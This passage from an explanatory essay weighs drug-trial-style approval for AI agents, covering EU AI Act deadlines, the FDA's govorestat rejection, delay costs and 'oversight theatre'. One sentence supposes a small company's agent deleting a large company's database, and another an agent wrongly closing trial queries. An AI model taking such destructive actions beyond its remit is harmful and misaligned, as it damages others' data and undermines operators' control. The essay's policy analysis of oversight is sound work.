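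These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III. Other high-risk systems, such as AI in certain regulated products, follow in 2028. However, a new rule has prohibited deployers since 2 December 2026 from using AI to generate intimate images of people without consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

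Annex III covers uses such as hiring and judging whether a person is creditworthy. A bank's agent that assesses applicants for personal loans would normally fall under it. The data-query agent probably would not, despite its access to medical information, because handling trial queries is not on the list.

### The case against copying the trial system

Outside approval can do harm even when the regulator is right to be cautious. About 3,000 people in the United States have galactosemia, and BioSpace's *Applied Therapeutics Crashes After FDA Rejection of Rare Disease Drug* reports that they had no approved treatment. The FDA's refusal to approve govorestat kept a useful drug from them if it works, and spared them side effects and false hope if it doesn't. A regulator tends to hear more about harmful drugs it approved than about useful drugs it refused, because patients harmed by a drug can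 identify it, while patients a refused drug would have helped often never know.

Delay would be a bigger problem for agents because they change more often. Suppose the data-query agent wrongly closes five queries a week and the CRO has a corrected version ready. A compulsory 30-day wait would allow about 21 more wrong closures. In trials, a sponsor may change the protocol at once to remove an immediate danger to patients and inform the regulator afterwards. A rule for agents would need the same exception, and some way to stop companies from describing every update as an urgent fix.

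The expense would also fall unevenly. A large bank can pay for a long application, but a small firm might give up on a harmless agent. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, set requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But size is a crude guide to danger, since a small company's agent can delete a large company's database. DeBardeleben would match the controls to what the agent can change and how hard those changes are to undo, so a drafting assistant would need far fewer controls than an agent that can alter records.

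Rules can also produce paperwork instead of safety, as with Aventis's memos to file in the Ketek trial. Baum and colleagues fear similar "oversight theatre" with agents, in which a company keeps a written agenda and a schedule of inspections but never changes what the agent does. An approval system could make this worse by rewarding the company with the most complete file. It could instead ask companies to show that their reviewers catch planted errors, which would be harder to fake.

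The objections are strongest against reviewing every agent and every update. They are much weaker where a few products carry most of the risk, such as the largest developers' newest models, or where an agent could do something irreversible. A regulator could approve such an agent for a defined use, list the changes its operator may make freely, and require a new application for the rest. FDA similarly approves a drug for a particular disease and dose, and the company must apply again to sell it for another.
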